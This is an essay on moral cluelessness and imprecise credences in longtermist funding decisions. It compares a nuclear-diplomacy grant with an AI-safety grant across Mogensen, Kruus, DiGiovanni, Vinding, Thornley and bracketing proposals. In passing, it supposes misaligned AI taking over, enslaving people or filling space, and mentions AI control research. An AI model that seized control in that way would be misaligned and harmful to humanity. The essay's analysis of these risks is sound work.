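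In the original example, F was 800 and reducing p by one percentage point was worth 8.01. If aliens would get 600 from the resources we left behind, an earlier catastrophe that ended humanity would reduce total value by only 200 plus N. Reducing p by one percentage point would then be worth 2.01.

The AI grant may lose none of its value. If an AI killed or enslaved everyone and then spread through space, it would keep the aliens out too. This kind of takeover would be worse than extinction, and lowering q by one point would still be worth 9.8.

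These figures are very rough. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, and the proponents themselves call the 90% speculative. The 84% depends on the disputed assumption that we should make decisions as if we were also choosing for any exact copies of us elsewhere in the universe.

The nuclear grant would still have a positive value after a 75% cut. The more serious problem is that the fraction might be above 100%, because aliens might treat digital minds and animals better than we would. If they would get 880 from the same resources instead of 600, lowering p by one percentage point would be worth −0.79. A funder who has no idea how kind aliens are likely to be therefore has another reason to doubt the sign of the grant's value.

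### Two admissible views

To see how these doubts affect the two grants, suppose the funder's evidence cannot rule out either of two views. The hopeful view is the original example, in which a bad transition to AGI leaves nothing of value. On the bleak view, even a good transition leads to a future worth only 200, because it contains so much suffering, and a bad transition is much worse than extinction. Both views keep p at 0.02, q at 0.2 and N at 1.

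| | Hopeful view | Bleak view |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 | 200 |
| X | 0 | −1,800 |
| F | 800 | −200 |
| One point off p | 8.01 | −1.99 |
| One point off q | 9.8 | 19.6 |

On the bleak view, F is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 1,800, or −200. The good outcome is still the most likely, but the bad one is so terrible that humanity's survival until AGI is harmful in expectation. The nuclear grant's expected value is therefore positive on one view and negative on the other. If both views are in the funder's representor, maximality does not rank the grant above or below doing nothing.

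The calculation already includes the people a nuclear war would kill, as N, and N would have to be greater than 200 to make the total positive on the bleak view. If N were 100, lowering p by one percentage point would still be worth 9 on one view and −1 on the other. Counting these deaths therefore doesn't settle the matter, just as adding a dollar to the prize for red didn't settle the choice there.

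The funder could avoid this indeterminacy by putting a limit on how likely the bleak view is. If c is the credence in the bleak view, reducing p by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (801 − 1,000c), which is positive as long as c is below 80.1%. A funder who found the bleak view quite plausible, but could defend a ceiling of 60%, would still have reason to make the nuclear grant. So the argument works only if the representor contains at least one probability function that makes a terrible future likely enough to outweigh the good ones.

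Mogensen admits that nobody has a convincing theory of how wide a representor should be, and that the case for a wide one rests largely on intuition. Mogensen's intuition is that our evidence about the distant future is so thin and mixed that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to narrow the range.

### Complete ignorance

Kruus also starts from ignorance about the distant future but reaches a different conclusion. Kruus defines *strong axiological cluelessness* as complete ignorance about how good or bad the world will be thousands or millions of years from now. ("Axiological" means "to do with value".) *Weak axiological cluelessness* is partial ignorance that is still serious enough to affect our decisions. Kruus thinks the strong form may be true and the weak form probably is.

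Most of the evidence concerns forecasting. In a 20-year study of political and economic forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Population and climate models seldom project more than 130 years ahead, but estimates of the value of preventing extinction often assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. This difference is a reason for caution about those estimates, although forecasting who will win an election is not much like forecasting whether people will generally be happy.

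Kruus argues that if we are completely ignorant, every utopia we can imagine has an equally plausible dystopia. The probabilities should then be symmetrical around zero, which makes the expected value of the long-term future exactly zero. With F at 0, lowering p by a point is worth only the 0.01 that comes from N. This is very small but positive, so the funder can compare it with other ways of saving lives. If F were indeterminate instead, the funder could not even say that the value was positive.

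*Axiological Cluelessness* compares a programme against biological catastrophes with global health charities by reworking the estimate that Thorstad criticised. Under strong cluelessness, the loss from extinction is only the remaining lives of about 8 billion people, at 50 years each, or 4 × 10¹¹ years. That is 25,000 times less than the original 10¹⁶ years, so the range of $18 to $50 per year of life becomes $450,000 to $1.25 million. Kruus finds that, on five of six estimates, the programme costs more per year of life than the best health charities, at about $100.

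The strong form is weak because it infers symmetry from ignorance. Kruus cites Greaves to support matching each utopia with a dystopia, but Greaves defends that kind of reasoning only for simple cluelessness, where the stories on both sides are mirror images. The reasons for and against expecting a good future do not mirror each other in this way, so anyone who accepts Greaves's distinction should conclude that F is indeterminate here, not zero.

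Under weak cluelessness, the result depends heavily on how many people there will be. Kruus calculates that with the largest population estimates, the expected value reaches 10¹⁴ lives if a good future is barely more than 50% likely, but with the smallest it falls short even if a good future is certain. Kruus concludes that a 50.1% chance of a good future would make the biological programme cheaper than the health charities on four of the six estimates.

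That threshold looks too low. If the future will bring either a gain or a loss of 10¹⁶ years of life, a 50.1% chance of the gain leaves an expected gain of only 0.2% of that. Each year of life then costs 500 times as much as in the original estimate, or $9,000 to $25,000 instead of $18 to $50. For a year to cost $100, the chance of a good future would have to be 59% at the lower end of the original range and 75% at the upper end. Few people could defend either probability for the world a million years from now.

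### Why the AI grant might escape

In the example with two views, the AI grant has a positive expected value on both. It also has a higher expected value than the nuclear grant on both views if each grant reduces its risk by one percentage point. Preventing a nuclear war is good over the long run only if the future after AGI is good, whereas the AI grant is good as long as W is higher than X, even if both are negative.

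Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill made this point in a 2021 paper that Kruus quotes. They wrote that in the cases they had in mind "there will be a long-lasting civilisation either way", and that work on AI safety can improve it even if its continuation would be bad.

But this escape doesn't always work. Suppose the nuclear grant took two points off p for every point that the AI grant took off q. On the hopeful view, the nuclear grant would be worth 16.02 and the AI grant 9.8. On the bleak view, they would be worth −3.98 and 19.6. The funder could still say that the AI grant was better than nothing, since its value is positive on both views, but not that it was better than the nuclear grant.

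The escape also works only for AI catastrophes that are followed by something good or bad. If AI would kill everyone and then do nothing further, X is zero, and preventing the catastrophe is good only if W is positive. If W is −100, lowering q by one percentage point would be worth −0.98. An AI grant that only prevents extinction therefore has the same problem as the nuclear grant, but one that prevents permanent tyranny or vast suffering does not.

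### Why DiGiovanni thinks it does not

DiGiovanni argues that even this kind of AI work faces the same problem. The essay is part of a sequence called *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, where *unawareness* means not having thought of some possibilities, or having thought of them only vaguely.

Vagueness is a problem because an outcome such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers many different futures. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might fill the whole reachable universe with paperclips, or fill 99% of it and leave the rest to humans. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to weight the first future at 80% and the second at 20%, or the reverse. Dividing outcomes more finely helps only up to a point, because each new category is still vague and there are soon too many to think about.

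Possibilities that nobody has thought of are even harder to weigh. DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. You might support this for years before it occurs to you that public sympathy could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. You should then presumably suspect that there are other drawbacks, but to estimate how many there are and how serious they are, you would need to know why you think of some possibilities and not others. People who like to act may notice mostly the reasons for acting, and everyone is influenced by what they happen to read and whom they talk to. DiGiovanni claims only that nobody knows whether these biases make us too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

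An intervention is good on balance only if two conditions hold. The first is *outcome robustness*: changing the target in the intended direction would be an improvement. In the two-stage model, this is the assumption that W is higher than X. The assumption may not hold, because some humans are cruel and some misaligned AIs might be fairly benign, though it seems obvious if we think of kind humans and ruthless machines. On a third view, with W at 200 and X at 400, lowering q by one point is worth −1.96.

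The second is *implementation robustness*, which means that the intervention moves its target in the intended direction and has no side effects that outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which is meant to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. This research could make AI companies complacent, and so raise the risk it was supposed to lower. It could also affect the chance of another disaster, such as a war between great powers fought with new weapons of mass destruction.

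DiGiovanni illustrates this with a range for each effect. Work on AI control might lower the chance that misaligned AIs take over and settle space by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1. It might also raise the chance of a future under relatively benevolent humans by up to 1 point, or lower it by up to half a point. If we apply the first range to q, the AI grant is worth between −9.8 and 19.6 on the hopeful view and between −19.6 and 39.2 on the bleak one, so its value could now be positive or negative on either view.

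DiGiovanni admits to having invented these ranges, and says that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ones. That conclusion may be too hasty, because a range that includes harm only shows what would follow if the funder could not rule harm out. It isn't evidence that the funder is in that position. Some AI projects are much less likely to backfire than others, and evidence about a particular project could move the whole range above zero.

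In a 2026 restatement, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni asks what a better informed and more capable version of ourselves would expect from each option. If our understanding is too coarse to say, we have no impartial reason to choose one option over another. The funder would then have no impartial reason to choose between the nuclear grant, the AI grant and keeping the money, but could still have other kinds of reason, such as a special concern for people alive today. The argument also doesn't settle whether the funder may use *bracketing*, which means deciding by the consequences one is not clueless about and setting the rest aside.

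## Replies to the indeterminacy argument

If the indeterminacy argument is right, the funder has no impartial reason to prefer the nuclear grant to leaving $20 million in the bank. Many people find that hard to believe, and critics have disputed almost every step of the argument. Some think the unknown effects of a grant cancel out. Others argue for a single credence, or for a less demanding rule than maximality, and a few would keep the money until we know more.

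### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The simplest reply is that effects nobody can foresee are as likely to be good as bad, so they add nothing to a grant's expected value and only the effects the funder can foresee count. Rethink Priorities has used this reply for uncertainty about AI. If we apply it to everything after AGI, F is zero and only N is left, as with Kruus's strong cluelessness.

Ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming that unknown effects cancel out. That assumption requires *evidential symmetry*, meaning that for every way one act could turn out better, the evidence gives exactly as much support to a matching way the alternative could. Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road seems to meet this condition, but nuclear war doesn't. A world that has just been through a nuclear war differs from a peaceful one in ways that affect who builds AGI and how carefully,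 so a possible future for one has no exact match in the other. Defenders of complex cluelessness therefore deny that such effects cancel.

Even a slight asymmetry between the good and bad futures can outweigh N. Suppose the future after AGI will be worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If the chance of the good future is exactly 50%, F is zero. At 49.95%, F is −1, which fully offsets N, and at any lower chance the nuclear grant does harm in expectation. So a funder who relies on cancelling has to defend a credence to within 0.05 percentage points.

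Some people doubt that even helping the old lady is a symmetrical case. In an online discussion started by Pablo Stafforini (2019), *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a commenter called MichaelA pointed out that people who see you help might become a little kinder. It is less plausible that seeing kindness would make them crueller. Some of them might then give to charities that save lives, which might increase the population, and that might raise the risk of extinction. Another commenter suggested a more symmetrical example, in which you choose whether to help the old lady on Monday or Tuesday. MichaelA replied that people use social media more on Tuesdays, so more of them might hear about it.

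MichaelA concluded that cluelessness is a matter of degree, and that we should keep using expected values with some caution because thinking through every such chain of events would take more time than it is worth. The other commenter replied that this could equally be a reason to think we are clueless about almost everything. Their disagreement hardly matters for the nuclear grant. We can reasonably ignore a chain of events that leads from a pedestrian crossing to human extinction, but not life after AGI, which is most of what the grant was supposed to protect.

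### Precise credences

The indeterminacy argument also needs the funder to have a set of probabilities. John Halstead, in the discussion of Mogensen's paper, thinks it is never rational to stop there, and recommends a paper by Adam Elga, whose work on dividing a budget between risks came up earlier. Elga's argument uses two bets on some proposition H:

- Bet A loses you $10 if H is true and wins you $15 if it is false.
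- Bet B wins you $15 if H is true and loses you $10 if it is false.

Suppose someone offers you bet A and, as soon as you have decided, bet B. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false, so taking both wins you $5 whatever happens. If your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Because each bet has a negative expected value at some credences in that range, maximality allows you to refuse both and so turn down a certain $5. Someone with a precise credence who follows expected value would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%.

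Michael St Jules, another participant, proposed applying maximality to whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every probability function, so a plan to refuse both is irrational from the start. But once you have refused bet A, you may still refuse bet B. St Jules notes that people with precise credences can be in the same position. Someone with a credence of 30% who refused bet A by mistake should still refuse bet B, which is worth −$2.50 to them. This is a fair answer, but you might refuse bet A only because you intend to take bet B, and your credences would not require you to take bet B when it arrives.

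Even if Elga is right that you should have a precise credence, his two bets don't show which one, and the funder needs to know. In the last section's example, reducing p by one point is worth 3.01 if your credence in the bleak view is 50%, and −0.49 if it is 85%. DiGiovanni objects to precise numbers because nobody can say where they should come from without being arbitrary.

Giving every view equal credence doesn't help much, because the answer depends on how many views the funder lists. If the funder adds a third view, on which F is −1,001 and a point off p is worth −10, the value of a point off p falls from 3.01 with two views to −1.33 with three. The funder may have learned nothing new about the future and only thought a little longer about how bad it could be. MichaelA suggested treating each probability function as a model and taking a weighted average, arguing that we are usually at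 least slightly more convinced by one argument than another. That is true of many everyday questions, but the weights are themselves credences, so anyone who found the original credence arbitrary will find the weights arbitrary too.

A more modest version of the reply is that the funder should pick a number, even an arbitrary one, and act on it, because the $20 million has to go somewhere. This seems fine as a practical way to reach a decision. But the indeterminacy argument denies that the funder has grounds for believing the nuclear grant is better than the alternatives, and picking a number this way doesn't provide any.

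Halstead also thinks the case for cluelessness proves too much, since it seems to apply to decisions about your own life. Smoking might make you look cool and help you find a desirable partner, so it is uncertain whether its overall effect on you is good or bad, yet it is irrational to smoke. Max Daniel replied that our own welfare is much easier to influence than the welfare of everyone who will ever live. You can quit a job that turns out badly, but you can't undo saving a drowning child who grows up to be a dictator. There is also less time for things to go wrong in our own lives, because most of us have only a few decades left and the universe will last much longer.

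This is a good reason to worry more about charity than about cigarettes. However, Daniel makes exceptions for preventing human extinction and acquiring resources for improving the long-term future, and thinks these are the only two kinds of act we can justifiably call good in expectation. Daniel said much the same when asked again in 2023, but considers it a serious mistake to find it obvious that either is good in expectation.

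### Degrees of justification

Recent critics have concentrated on maximality. In 2026 the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, held a competition for essays criticising DiGiovanni's sequence. It drew 76 entries, and several of those collected in the Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) attack maximality directly. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on related questions, so they included some of the people most committed to the argument. Aldred and Tremlett reported in *Results* (2026) that the judges saw some promise in the best essays but had not significantly changed their minds. The judges therefore withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, which is still open.

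Magnus Vinding shared second place for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Vinding knew the judges and wrote as "unsharp" so that they would read the essay without knowing who wrote it.

Vinding objects that maximality lets a single probability function block a preference that all the others support. Suppose a group of people will be tortured for the rest of their lives unless you act. On nearly every function in your representor, acting prevents most or all of the torture, but on one function it adds a nanosecond of torture. Maximality then gives you no reason to prefer acting to doing nothing. If you later find very weak evidence that rules out the nanosecond, you then have a strict preference for acting. It is odd that this weak evidence should matter so much when much stronger earlier evidence made no difference. The boundaries of a representor are also vague, so there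 may be no clear answer to whether that one function belongs in it.

Vinding would rather say that one option can be better than another to a degree. The essay illustrates this with a simple measure, which Vinding doesn't firmly endorse. It compares an option with doing nothing by dividing the midpoint of the option's range of expected values by half the range's width. An option scores 1 if its range lies entirely above zero and −1 if its range lies entirely below zero.

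If the hopeful and bleak views mark the ends of the range, a nuclear grant that lowers p by one point is worth between −1.99 and 8.01. The midpoint is 3.01 and half the width is 5, so the grant scores 3.01/5, or about 0.60. This measure gives a fairly strong case for making the grant, whereas maximality gave none.

When neither of two options is better on every function, we can compare them by dividing the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. The last section left one comparison unresolved, in which the nuclear grant lowers p by two points for every point the AI grant lowers q.

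| | Lowest value | Highest value | Midpoint | Half the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear grant | −3.98 | 16.02 | 6.02 | 10 |
| AI grant | 9.8 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 4.9 |

The midpoints differ by 8.68 and the half-widths add up to 14.9, so the AI grant is better to degree 0.58.

Mogensen liked the objections to maximality but wasn't sure how to understand the alternative. Maximality answers the question of whether the funder should prefer one grant to another. That looks like a yes-or-no question, so it is unclear what an answer of "0.58 yes" would mean.

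Clifton found the idea of graded preferences novel and interesting, but worried about this way of measuring them because adding a background event unrelated to the choice can change how two options rank. Vinding replied with an example that uses four probability functions and a background event that is bad under the first two and good under the other two.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of the range |
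|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| The background event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A plus the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Including the event moves option B ahead of option A, even though the event happens whichever option you choose. Vinding thinks this might be acceptable, because the comparison is about what we expect of the total outcome. Still, it is hard to see why the choice between two grants should depend on, say, the welfare of aliens whom neither grant could affect. Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the *differences* between the options. Here the differences are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the midpoint is zero, and the event doesn't change them. But this rule can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

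DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of maximality but thinks Vinding's measure has the same problem. The measure depends on the two ends of the range, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that either the good end or the bad end is further from zero. Vinding accepts that a score near zero may be too vague to guide anyone, but expects this to happen much less often than indeterminacy does under maximality.

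The nuclear grant's score depends heavily on the ends of the range of admissible values. It is positive as long as the worst value is above −8.01. If the funder admits the third view, on which reducing p by a point is worth −10, the midpoint falls to about −1 and the score to −0.11. Vinding objected that a single extreme probability function can block a preference under maximality, but under the midpoint measure such a function can reverse one. Vinding says that graded approaches needn't use midpoints, and another measure may avoid this problem, but it would have to give extreme functions less weight, and the funder would need to know how much less.

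### Third options and coin flips

Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* won first prize. Thornley mainly argues, without changing maximality, that it rules out more than DiGiovanni thinks.

Suppose you are so clueless about some proposition that your representor includes probabilities below 1% and above 99%. You can bet on the proposition, which saves 100 people if it is true, bet against it, which saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet saves more than one person in expectation on every probability function in your representor. For instance, if the probability is below 1%, betting on the proposition saves less than one person in expectation. So by maximality you have no reason to prefer either bet to saving one person for certain.

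But you could flip a coin to decide which gamble to take. If the probability of the proposition is x, the flip saves ½ × 100x + ½ × 100(1 − x) people in expectation, which equals 50 for any x. So even under maximality, flipping the coin is better than saving one person for certain. Thornley also thinks it would plainly be wrong to save only one person even if you had no coin.

More generally, if an option isn't the best on any function in the representor, then (given some mathematical conditions) some lottery over the other options beats it on all of them. Thornley's example is a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, the sort of wish-granting charity that Mogensen compared with bed nets. No amount of armchair reflection would convince you that giving $5 does more good than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, so Thornley concludes that giving exactly $5 is never the best option. You must then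 be justified in preferring some lottery to it, so DiGiovanni is wrong to say that we are never justified in preferring one act to another.

One reader noticed that this example doesn't rule out $5 being tied for best. If a cent makes no difference, $5 is neither better nor worse than $4.99 or $5.01.

Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best according to at least one probability function in your representor, the set of probability functions that represents your beliefs. You can usually find one by asking what probabilities you would give if forced to name them, and then maximising expected value. Thornley said this takes us "almost back to where we began", but later conceded that this may have been an overstatement, since someone following the rule could use one probability function today and a different one tomorrow.

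Thornley's rule permits the funder to make either of the two grants in the table above. The nuclear grant is the best option on the hopeful view, with 16.02 against 9.8, and the AI grant is the best on the bleak view. The rule forbids keeping the money, which is worth nothing on both views, but only because the AI grant is good on both, and DiGiovanni thinks AI work could backfire. If a point *added* to q is a possible result, the AI grant could be worth −19.6 on the bleak view, where the nuclear grant is worth −3.98. Keeping the money would then be the best option on one function, so the rule would permit that too.

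Clifton called this "a really neat argument" but wasn't persuaded that being best on one probability function is a strong reason to choose an option. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, on which it would be best to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton thinks such limited support shouldn't override common-sense morality or any other plausible ethical view. Clifton is also suspicious of the coin flip, because once the coin has landed you have one of the two gambles, and you don't prefer either of them to saving one person. You would therefore have a reason to flip the coin but, however it landed, no reason to go through with the gamble. Thornley replies that the rule never requires anyone to flip a coin and uses lotteries only to exclude bad options.

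### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody can predict where AI will lead, just as nobody at the time could predict the effects of the printing press. Cowen regarded human extinction as one distant possibility among many, and didn't think that was a good enough reason to hold back on AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied a few days later in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander argued that if you really have no idea whether a claim is true, you should give it a probability of 50%, which would be alarming for human extinction. Past cases don't settle the question, because none of humanity's many important inventions has killed everyone, but when a more intelligent human species has appeared, its predecessors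 have tended to disappear.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason for calm, but this is compatible with the indeterminacy argument. The argument gives a funder no more reason to keep the $20 million than to spend it on nuclear diplomacy, and it doesn't imply that a nuclear war or AGI would turn out well.

Alexander's default of 50% is a stronger objection to the indeterminacy argument, since a funder who could always fall back on it would never need a set of probabilities. But this repeats the case for precise credences and has the same weakness, which is that the answer depends on how many views the funder counts. The nuclear grant was good when credence was split equally between two views but bad when it was split among three.

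### Saving the money for later

Perhaps the funder doesn't need to decide yet. Stafforini replied to Mogensen that even if we lack good evidence for most attempts to shape the distant future, a donor can still save money and spend it when the evidence is better. The effects of saving don't seem radically uncertain in the same way.

Stafforini credited the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano with having made similar points years before. Christiano's case for waiting, in *The best reason to give later*, was that researchers had rigorously assessed only a very small fraction of the ways to do good, so donors would probably be able to identify better ones soon. Vinding's essay reaches a similar conclusion using graded preferences, and recommends research to improve our estimates and building up money and talent that people can redirect later. Newly discovered drawbacks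 tend to ruin specific plans, but saved money can still go to a different plan.

Other participants in the 2019 discussion pointed out that somebody has to spend the money eventually. One asked why we should expect to be less clueless later if we are clueless now. Future decision-makers might choose badly, and our savings would let them do so on a larger scale. Another participant added that a large enough fund might attract groups with the political or military power to take it.

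DiGiovanni extends the worry to learning. Studying an intervention might make it more salient to you and lead you to attempt something worse than you would have otherwise. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* questions why this should be a special problem for people who want to help everyone impartially, when learning works reasonably well in many other areas of life. It grants that learning can have strange results for people with imprecise credences. New information can widen their range of probabilities, and some of them would pay to avoid free information.

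These are reasons to be less confident in saving, but it seems excessive to conclude that learning more is no better than staying ignorant. The main difficulty for the nuclear grant is that the funder may not have enough time to learn. When Christiano and Hanson wrote, a donor could expect to wait decades for better evidence. If AGI is three years away, the funder has only three years to learn about life after AGI, and much of what matters, such as whether digital minds are suffering, may become clear only long after AGI arrives, if ever.

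MacAskill has estimated that a large donor might give away only 5% of their current charitable budget before the end of 2029 and save the rest for the period when AI progress becomes extremely fast. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) puts the right figure at 30 to 50%. Whoever is right about AI projects, money held back until after AGI can't reduce earlier risks. Waiting to find out whether the future is worth protecting therefore means not funding efforts to prevent, for example, a nuclear war in 2028.

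## Weighing only the effects that can be estimated

A funder who cannot tell whether life after AGI will be good could still base decisions on the deaths a nuclear war would cause and ignore the effects they cannot estimate.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) turns this idea, known as bracketing, into a formal rule. Bracketing doesn't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, so F doesn't have to be zero.

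One example is Mogensen's choice between a charity that gives out bed nets and one that grants wishes to sick children. A donation for nets is worth 10 to a child it saves from malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations get −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if you grant the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if you buy nets, because nobody knows how a larger population would affect resources. The wish then has a total expected value of 6, and the nets have one between −60 and 15. Neither option is better across the whole range, so maximality doesn't rank one above the other. If you set future generations aside, the nets are better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

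The nuclear grant has the same structure. In the example with a hopeful and a bleak view, lowering p by one percentage point is worth 0.01 to people alive now. It is worth 8 to everyone after AGI on the hopeful view and −2 on the bleak one. Bracketing removes the 8 and the −2 and leaves the 0.01, which is a reason to make the grant.

### Two versions of the rule

A comparison is clear if every probability function in the representor agrees on it. In *bottom-up bracketing*, we compare the options for each person separately, leave out everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and add up the welfare of the rest.

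*Top-down bracketing* is based on every group whose combined welfare gives a clear comparison between two options, but would no longer do so if anyone else were added. One option is better than the other if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose the welfare of three people depends on your choice and on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

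| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

Option A is clearly better for Ann. It is better for Ben only if the event is more than two-thirds likely, and for Cara only if it is less than one-third likely, so their comparisons are unclear. Bottom-up bracketing excludes Ben and Cara, so the result is option A, which is better for Ann. But the three together get 11 from option A and 20 from option B, whether or not the event happens. The comparison is clear for the whole group, so the result of top-down bracketing is option B.

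Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it never contradicts a comparison of total welfare that is already clear, while the bottom-up version can lead to choosing an option that is certain to produce less welfare.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle, because each comparison may drop different people. Kollin and colleagues construct a case in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1. Someone with such a ranking might accept a series of trades and end up with something strictly worse than they started with. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues rule out any plan that is clearly worse in total, then apply bracketing to the rest. They admit that this may not always recommend gathering information when it should, which is a drawback for a funder considering whether to pay for research first.

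### Are the beneficiaries people or places?

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the bottom-up version by arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people. Ann would object if you chose option B, but given what you know, neither Ben nor Cara has grounds to object to either option. If one person has a complaint against option B and nobody has one against option A, you should choose option A. The paper shared second place with Vinding's entry in August's EA Forum competition.

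The essay supports this with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. In an endless line of people, there is exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If each of them becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at every level, so the overall pattern is the same even though everyone has gained. We can see that gain by comparing each person's welfare before and after, but not by looking only at the pattern.

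The point about infinite populations is a good one, but it doesn't help much with Ann, Ben and Cara. Adding up their welfare leaves nothing out, since the total includes Ann's 1. Choosing option A certainly reduces Ben and Cara's combined welfare by 10, and it seems odd to ignore this only because we don't know how they will share the loss.

Mogensen, one of the judges, raised the related difficulty that the result depends on how we pick people out. Suppose we give the name "Twiggy" to whoever would get 20 under option B. Twiggy is certain to lose 20 if you choose option A, so now somebody has a strong complaint against that option.

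Future people pose a serious problem for bracketing because a large donation changes who is born. Some people will exist only if you make the donation, and others only if you don't. If a happy life is better for someone than never existing, the donation is clearly better for the first group and clearly worse for the second. Bottom-up bracketing then keeps everyone in both groups, but nobody knows which group is larger, so it gives no verdict. Top-down bracketing gives no verdict either, because the donation is better for some groups of people and worse for others.

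DiGiovanni, another judge, thought the essay made bottom-up bracketing more plausible but still doubted that any well-motivated version could guide action. In the results that Aldred and Tremlett published, DiGiovanni explains that buying bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is unclear which effect is larger. This example is damaging because bracketing was designed to get the bed net case right. Clifton, the third judge, called the essay's argument compelling but had the same worry.

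In the comments, St Jules suggested matching each possible person in one future with a counterpart in the other, perhaps by shared ancestry. Comparisons between counterparts would often be unclear, so bracketing could drop these people. Impartial Partially replied that somebody who cares about individuals should not invent counterparts for them, and that when real people have complaints on both sides that nobody can weigh, the right answer is "indeterminate". That may well be true, but it doesn't help the funder choose a grant.

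The alternative is to treat regions of space and time as the beneficiaries, regardless of who lives in them. The Earth in the next few years would be one region, and a distant galaxy in a million years another. Clifton thinks this version is much more likely to give usable answers, but admits that such regions "don't seem morally relevant".

### Whether bracketing favours earlier risks

An AI catastrophe could also kill people alive now, so counting only those people doesn't automatically favour the nuclear grant. The comparison depends heavily on where the funder stops counting effects.

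Suppose the funder uses places and times, and is clueless about everything after AGI. If AGI is three years away, saving a 30-year-old from a nuclear war in 2028 counts for only a year or two of life, because the rest of that life comes after AGI. The AI grant would count for nothing, because an AI catastrophe takes away only years after AGI. This version strongly favors work on earlier risks, but only because it treats the deaths of eight billion living people as something we can't evaluate.

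If the funder uses people instead, Impartial Partially's version requires considering each person's whole life, including the part after AGI. Someone who survives a nuclear war in 2028 might live happily for another century or spend decades under a permanent tyranny. If those possibilities made it unclear whether survival would be good for them, bracketing would exclude living people as well.

So under the proposal, the funder has to judge that people alive today would be better off surviving than being killed. This is much easier to defend than a judgement about the next million years, because it covers decades and concerns people who can tell us that they want to live.

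Bracketing also sets aside only the effects that are unclear. The AI grant was worth making on both the hopeful and the bleak view, so if those are the only two views the funder can't rule out, there is nothing to bracket and the grant keeps its full value. Bracketing strengthens the case for working on earlier risks only if the long-run effects of AI work are unclear too, as DiGiovanni believes.

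Work on earlier risks could backfire too, as AI work could. Kollin and colleagues mention that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and that research meant to stop pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. They use these examples to cast doubt on long-run benefits, but the doubt also applies to near-term benefits, because a first strike would kill people alive now. If the funder can't tell whether a nuclear project makes war more or less likely, bracketing sets aside that project's effects too, and malaria nets remain an option. Crisis communication between governments seems less exposed to this problem than disarmament.

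### Present lives saved per dollar

If we count only the lives of people alive now, the expected number that a project saves is

chance of the catastrophe × deaths if it happens × share of the risk that the project removes

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

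They also asked about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, much like the project the funder is considering. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by 25%, and that spending $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. The spending would therefore cut the risk by an expected 2.5% (25% × 10%). The superforecasters estimated a 15% cut and a rise from 10% to 18%, which gives 1.2%. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, respondents considered better-known proposals, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, less important.

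The survey had no question about the average death toll, so the 400 million used below is an assumption based on a comparison with a 2022 forecasting tournament. In that tournament, 12 experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) by 2050 at 3.4%. That is about 0.12% a year, roughly half the yearly rate implied by the survey's 5%. If half of the wars covered by the survey's estimate would kill at least 800 million people, the average is at least 400 million.

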